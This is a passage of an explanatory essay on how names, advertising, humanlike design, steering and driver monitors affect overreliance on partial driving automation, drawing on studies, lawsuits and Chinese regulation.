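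Tesla's argument may be sound legally, but it is weaker psychologically. Beggiato's study showed that drivers can forget limits they have only read about. Drivers also keep seeing a feature's name long after they have dismissed a disclaimer. However, the DMV's decision concerns whether the advertising was misleading, and it doesn't show how many drivers looked away because of that advertising.

It is hard to prove that people saw a particular claim, even in court. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, broke up a class action by Tesla buyers. The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider (Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*).

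Researchers could test whether a system's name affects drivers' attention by comparing drivers before and after a name change. But Tesla dropped the Autopilot product and the name at about the same time, so any change in behavior could be due to either.

### China's limits on advertising

At a meeting in April 2025, China's industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers to stop using "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. The meeting followed a crash on March 29 in which a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier and three people died. Early reports suggested that driver assistance had been on until about two seconds before the collision.

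Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025) reports that some companies had been advertising cars as "L2.99999" to suggest that they were almost at Level 3. False advertising can bring a fine of five to ten times what the company spent on it. According to Soha's *Khoe bền, khoe công nghệ nhưng đây là danh sách từ ngữ*, a Vietnamese account of the rules, companies may no longer use the word "takeover" for Level 2 cars. The word implies that the driver had handed over the driving, which never happens in a partially automated car.

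China's restrictions have continued to grow. On October 10, 2026, four government departments published a draft notice that would require carmakers to advertise the limits of new features truthfully. It would also bar them from showing features in scenes that break traffic law or leading drivers to neglect their responsibility for safety (每日经济新闻's *多部门：汽车生产企业不得作虚假、夸大或引人误解的宣传* (2026)). Days later, the authorities gave the same message to more than 30 carmakers (Global Times' *Four Chinese authorities urge over 30 major automakers to strengthen testing* (2026)). China has also finalized its mandatory standard for partial automation, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers user instructions and training as well as the technology.

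These rules can't cover everything that shapes a buyer's expectations. In September 2024, a salesperson for the brand Aito took both hands off the wheel during a demonstration, and the car collided with a bus. Owners also keep the beliefs they already had. In October 2025, six months after the ministry's meeting, a Changan car using driver assistance hit a stalled trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi and killed a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and that investigators mainly blamed overreliance and distraction. A single crash doesn't show that the advertising rules failed, since nobody knows how many others they prevented.

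### A car called Iris

Like a name, a voice or a face can suggest abilities. The experiments give only limited support to the common advice that designers should avoid humanlike features. The reason given for this advice is that such features encourage anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a machine.

Waytz, Heafner and Epley, in *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), put 100 people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car. Others had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. The rest had the same automated car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice that spoke an adapted version of the script. Near the end, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car, and the researchers had designed this crash to be unavoidable.

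People with Iris stayed calmer in the crash than people with the unnamed automated car, judging by their heart rate and how startled they looked on video. Waytz and colleagues counted this calm as behavioral trust. When they combined it with questionnaire answers, overall trust was also higher with Iris. People with Iris also blamed their car less, although the other driver was at fault in every case.

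But the name and voice did not significantly increase how much people said they trusted or liked the car. This is a problem for the usability argument, because the humanlike features changed people's reactions without making the car more appealing.

Staying calm in a crash is also different from overrelying on the car. Participants in both automated cars looked away less than 3% of the time, so the experiment couldn't show whether Iris made people less watchful. The car drove well, so the extra trust was not necessarily excessive. Some of the calm may have come from hearing a voice in the car instead of an experimenter reading a script.

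### Robots that gave random advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to measuring overreliance. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols, then had to recall which symbol had marked one of them. A robot that had described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

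In the first experiment, 135 people met a life-sized humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. Its physical presence made no difference to how often people followed it. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. The robot disagreed at random and only two answers were possible, so its corrections were right about 28% of the time, as often as people's first answers were wrong.

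The second experiment, with 423 people online, varied how humanlike the robot was.

| Robot on the screen | People | Changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike body, with spoken reactions to their choices | 146 | 67.9% |
| Machine with a camera, with the same spoken reactions | 139 | 68.9% |
| The same machine, with answers in a text box only | 138 | 65.1% |

The humanlike robot persuaded people slightly more often than the plain machine that used text. A talking machine without a humanlike body did just as well as the humanlike robot, so speech seems to have mattered more than shape. Removing both speech and the humanlike body would have reduced the share of random corrections that people accepted by only about three percentage points. People who rated a robot as more intelligent followed it more, and they rated all three robots as highly intelligent.

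These percentages don't apply to driving, because participants couldn't check the robot's answer, whereas a driver can usually look at the road. But they suggest that even a barely humanlike machine can persuade people when they are unsure.

The effect of humanlike features may also depend on the setting. *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with around 6,000 participants. According to the German science news service idw, humanlike features can help in social fields such as care but be useless or even harmful in industry.

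People also distinguish between seeming human and seeming competent. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an on-screen assistant. Those who found it more humanlike tended to think it had their interests at heart. But after controlling for how intelligent it seemed, the researchers found no reliable link between how humanlike and how capable people thought it was.

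In *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, Hardin (2026) objects mainly to what a virtual character's face and voice imply about who is driving. NIO, Mercedes-Benz and MINI already put such characters in their cars, mostly for entertainment and similar functions. If a character starts to explain the car's driving, people may assume that it is the driver. In most designs it is separate from the driving software, and in the simplest ones it can only observe what the car does, as a passenger would. Its explanation for a sudden stop may therefore be a guess.

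One possible remedy is to use separate agents for driving and entertainment, but Hardin cites a study in which this made no significant difference to trust. Another is to connect the character to the driving software. This would make its explanations more accurate, but a passenger's complaints about slow driving might then lead the car to drive less safely. Hardin's paper proposes experiments on these problems but does not report any.

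The evidence therefore does not support a blanket rule against humanlike design. A better rule would be that designers should not give a machine a manner, or a label such as "Emergency Guide Robot", that implies abilities it lacks.

### Hands-free driving and steering that yields

If ease is the problem, designers could deliberately leave the driver some work, such as holding the wheel. But the kind of work matters. In a survey that IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes, 1,260 owners of four makes of car said how they would behave in several situations on a highway. Their systems differed in two ways:

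| | Hands-free on some roads | Driver must hold the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps helping when the driver steers a little | Ford BlueCruise | Nissan ProPILOT Assist |
| Stops helping when the driver steers | General Motors Super Cruise | Tesla Autopilot |

The owners watched a video in which their car came up behind a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of cars with steering that yields to the driver were 26% more likely than the others to say they would steer to one side of their lane. They were also 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, or 48% less likely if the pickup had been weaving. These percentages are relative, so if half of the other owners said they would keep their hands off, a 40% reduction would bring that to 30%.

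Most owners thought their system kept helping when they steered, whether or not it did, so the difference probably came from habit rather than knowledge of the design. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become reluctant to steer if they have to switch the system back on each time.

The system that is less trouble to use also seems to keep drivers more involved, which is good news for designers. But the evidence is fairly weak, because owners reported what they would do rather than what they had done, and each type of steering came from only two manufacturers, whose customers may differ in other ways.

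IIHS did not compare hands-free owners with hands-on owners, and a direct comparison is hard to find elsewhere. Indirect evidence is mixed. Holding the wheel helped drivers steer sooner in the 2023 simulator study but did not prevent every crash in Victor's test-track study. To settle the question, researchers could lend people the same car with the hands-on requirement randomly switched on or off, keep the camera monitoring the same, and count the failures each group misses.

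### When most reminders are false

Reminders add a different kind of work, and even an accurate monitor can produce a lot of it for no reason. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of lapses in attention and wrongly flags 5% of attentive moments, and the driver's attention has lapsed in 3% of its checks. In 10,000 checks, this would happen:

| | Reminder | No reminder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention has lapsed | 285 | 15 | 300 |
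| Driver is attentive | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 770 | 9,230 | 10,000 |

Of the 770 reminders, 485 (about 63%) are false. The monitor is right about 95% of the time, but attentive moments are so much more common than lapses that false reminders outnumber correct ones. If it checks every ten seconds, the driver gets about 17 false reminders an hour.

Catching every lapse would barely help, because 62% of the reminders would still be false. Reducing the rate of wrong flags from 5% to 1% would lower the share of false reminders to 25%.

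The most careful drivers need the monitor least, and they also have the most reason to think it is useless because a larger share of their reminders would be false. About 91% of reminders would be false for a driver whose attention lapses in only 0.5% of checks, compared with 11% for a driver who is distracted in 30% of checks.

One remedy is to wait for two flags in a row before giving a reminder. If the errors were independent and each lapse lasted through both checks, only about 8% of reminders would be false, and the monitor would still catch 90% of lapses. But the reminder would come ten seconds later, and a car at 108 km/h travels 300 meters in ten seconds. The errors are also probably not independent, since a camera that misreads a driver's sunglasses is likely to misread them again at the next check.

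### Cheating the monitor

IIHS notes that drivers often find audible alerts annoying. Drivers can avoid the alerts by switching off the assistance, which is harmless if they then drive attentively but loses any benefit the assistance had. They can also keep the assistance on and defeat the monitor.

City News Service describes drivers in China who hung a weight of a few hundred grams on one side of the steering wheel. In a car with only a torque sensor, the steady pull registered as a driver's hand and the warnings stopped. In response, China's new standard requires steering wheels that detect human skin, and cabin sensors that monitor the driver's behavior.

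These devices show that some people will go to some trouble to avoid reminders, but the remedy depends on their reason. A driver who is tired of false reminders might stop cheating if the monitor were more accurate. Greater accuracy would further annoy a driver who wants to watch a film, because he objects to correct reminders. He would stop only if the system were harder to fool or wouldn't run without a working monitor.

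A strict driver monitor could be less safe than a gentler one if more drivers cheat it. In a hypothetical example, a strict monitor catches 95% of lapses when it is working, but 20% of drivers defeat it, and they account for half of all lapses. It therefore catches only 47.5% of the total. A gentler monitor catches 80% of lapses when it is working, and the few drivers who defeat it account for 15% of all lapses, so it catches 68% of the total. The strict monitor would be safer if it were as hard to cheat as the gentler one, so monitors need testing with drivers who are trying to defeat them.

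### Can a system be easy to use and hard to overrely on?

Defenders of usability can reply that a system isn't truly usable unless people can tell when not to rely on it. Carsten and Martens took this view when they listed both calibrated trust and ease of use among their design principles. On this view, a car that is pleasant to use isn't easy to use safely if drivers can't tell that it may fail to stop for a stationary lorry.

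This is a sensible goal, but if "usable" already means "safe", usability can't conflict with safety by definition, and the word no longer helps a designer choose between an annoying sound and a silent icon. It is more useful to measure how much people like a design separately from how often they overrely on it. The results can then show whether a design does well on both measures or whether the two conflict.

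By that test, steering that yields to the driver is the most promising design for a car. A touch-sensing wheel is also promising because it gives fewer needless reminders and is harder to fool with a weight. Descriptive names require no extra effort from the driver. A display that clearly shows when lane centering has stopped is both easier to read and safer, as long as people notice it.

Comfort and safety still conflict when the comfort comes from not having to supervise the system. Many drivers would like to read messages in a partially automated car, and no display can make that safe. A sound each time the steering assistance stops would help drivers who are watching the road, but it might go off every few minutes where lane markings are patchy. Blocking the system on unsuitable roads prevents some misuse but also takes it away from careful drivers who would have used it well there.

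Extra effort is harder to justify in evacuation systems. An evacuee can't practice with a robot for a month or choose between competing models, so the robot has to be easy to follow at first sight. Making people stop and think could help them notice a bad direction, but it would delay everyone who received a good one. Making directions simple is therefore nearly always right, and protection against overreliance has to come mainly from cues that people can check quickly.

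### What carmakers gain from overtrust

Some of the conflict comes from what companies sell rather than what drivers need. Tesla charged as much as $15,000 for "Full Self-Driving", according to a complaint described in *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Tesla Hardware Promises Were False*. The owner who brought it paid $7,000 in 2020 and says he relied on statements by the company and Elon Musk about what the car's hardware could do. These are allegations, but the incentive is clear enough, because a feature that seems about to replace the driver is worth more to buyers than one they will always have to supervise.

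Overtrust can also cost a company money. If the Key Largo verdict survives the appeal, Tesla's share will be about $243 million, as much as the company would take in from 16,200 sales of a $15,000 package. Outsiders can't tell whether such verdicts outweigh the profit from ambitious marketing, because they don't know how many packages the marketing sells or how many crashes lead to lawsuits.

Competition makes it harder for any single company to market its system with restraint. If one carmaker says "driver assistance" while its rivals say "L2.99999", it may lose customers even if its car is just as good. A rule that binds every company removes that disadvantage, which is a good reason to regulate names and advertisements across the industry, as China has done. Analysts told Reuters that China's stricter rules would raise costs and slow the technology's adoption. Slower adoption is a loss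 if the systems prevent crashes, but a benefit if people were buying them because they misunderstood what the systems could do.
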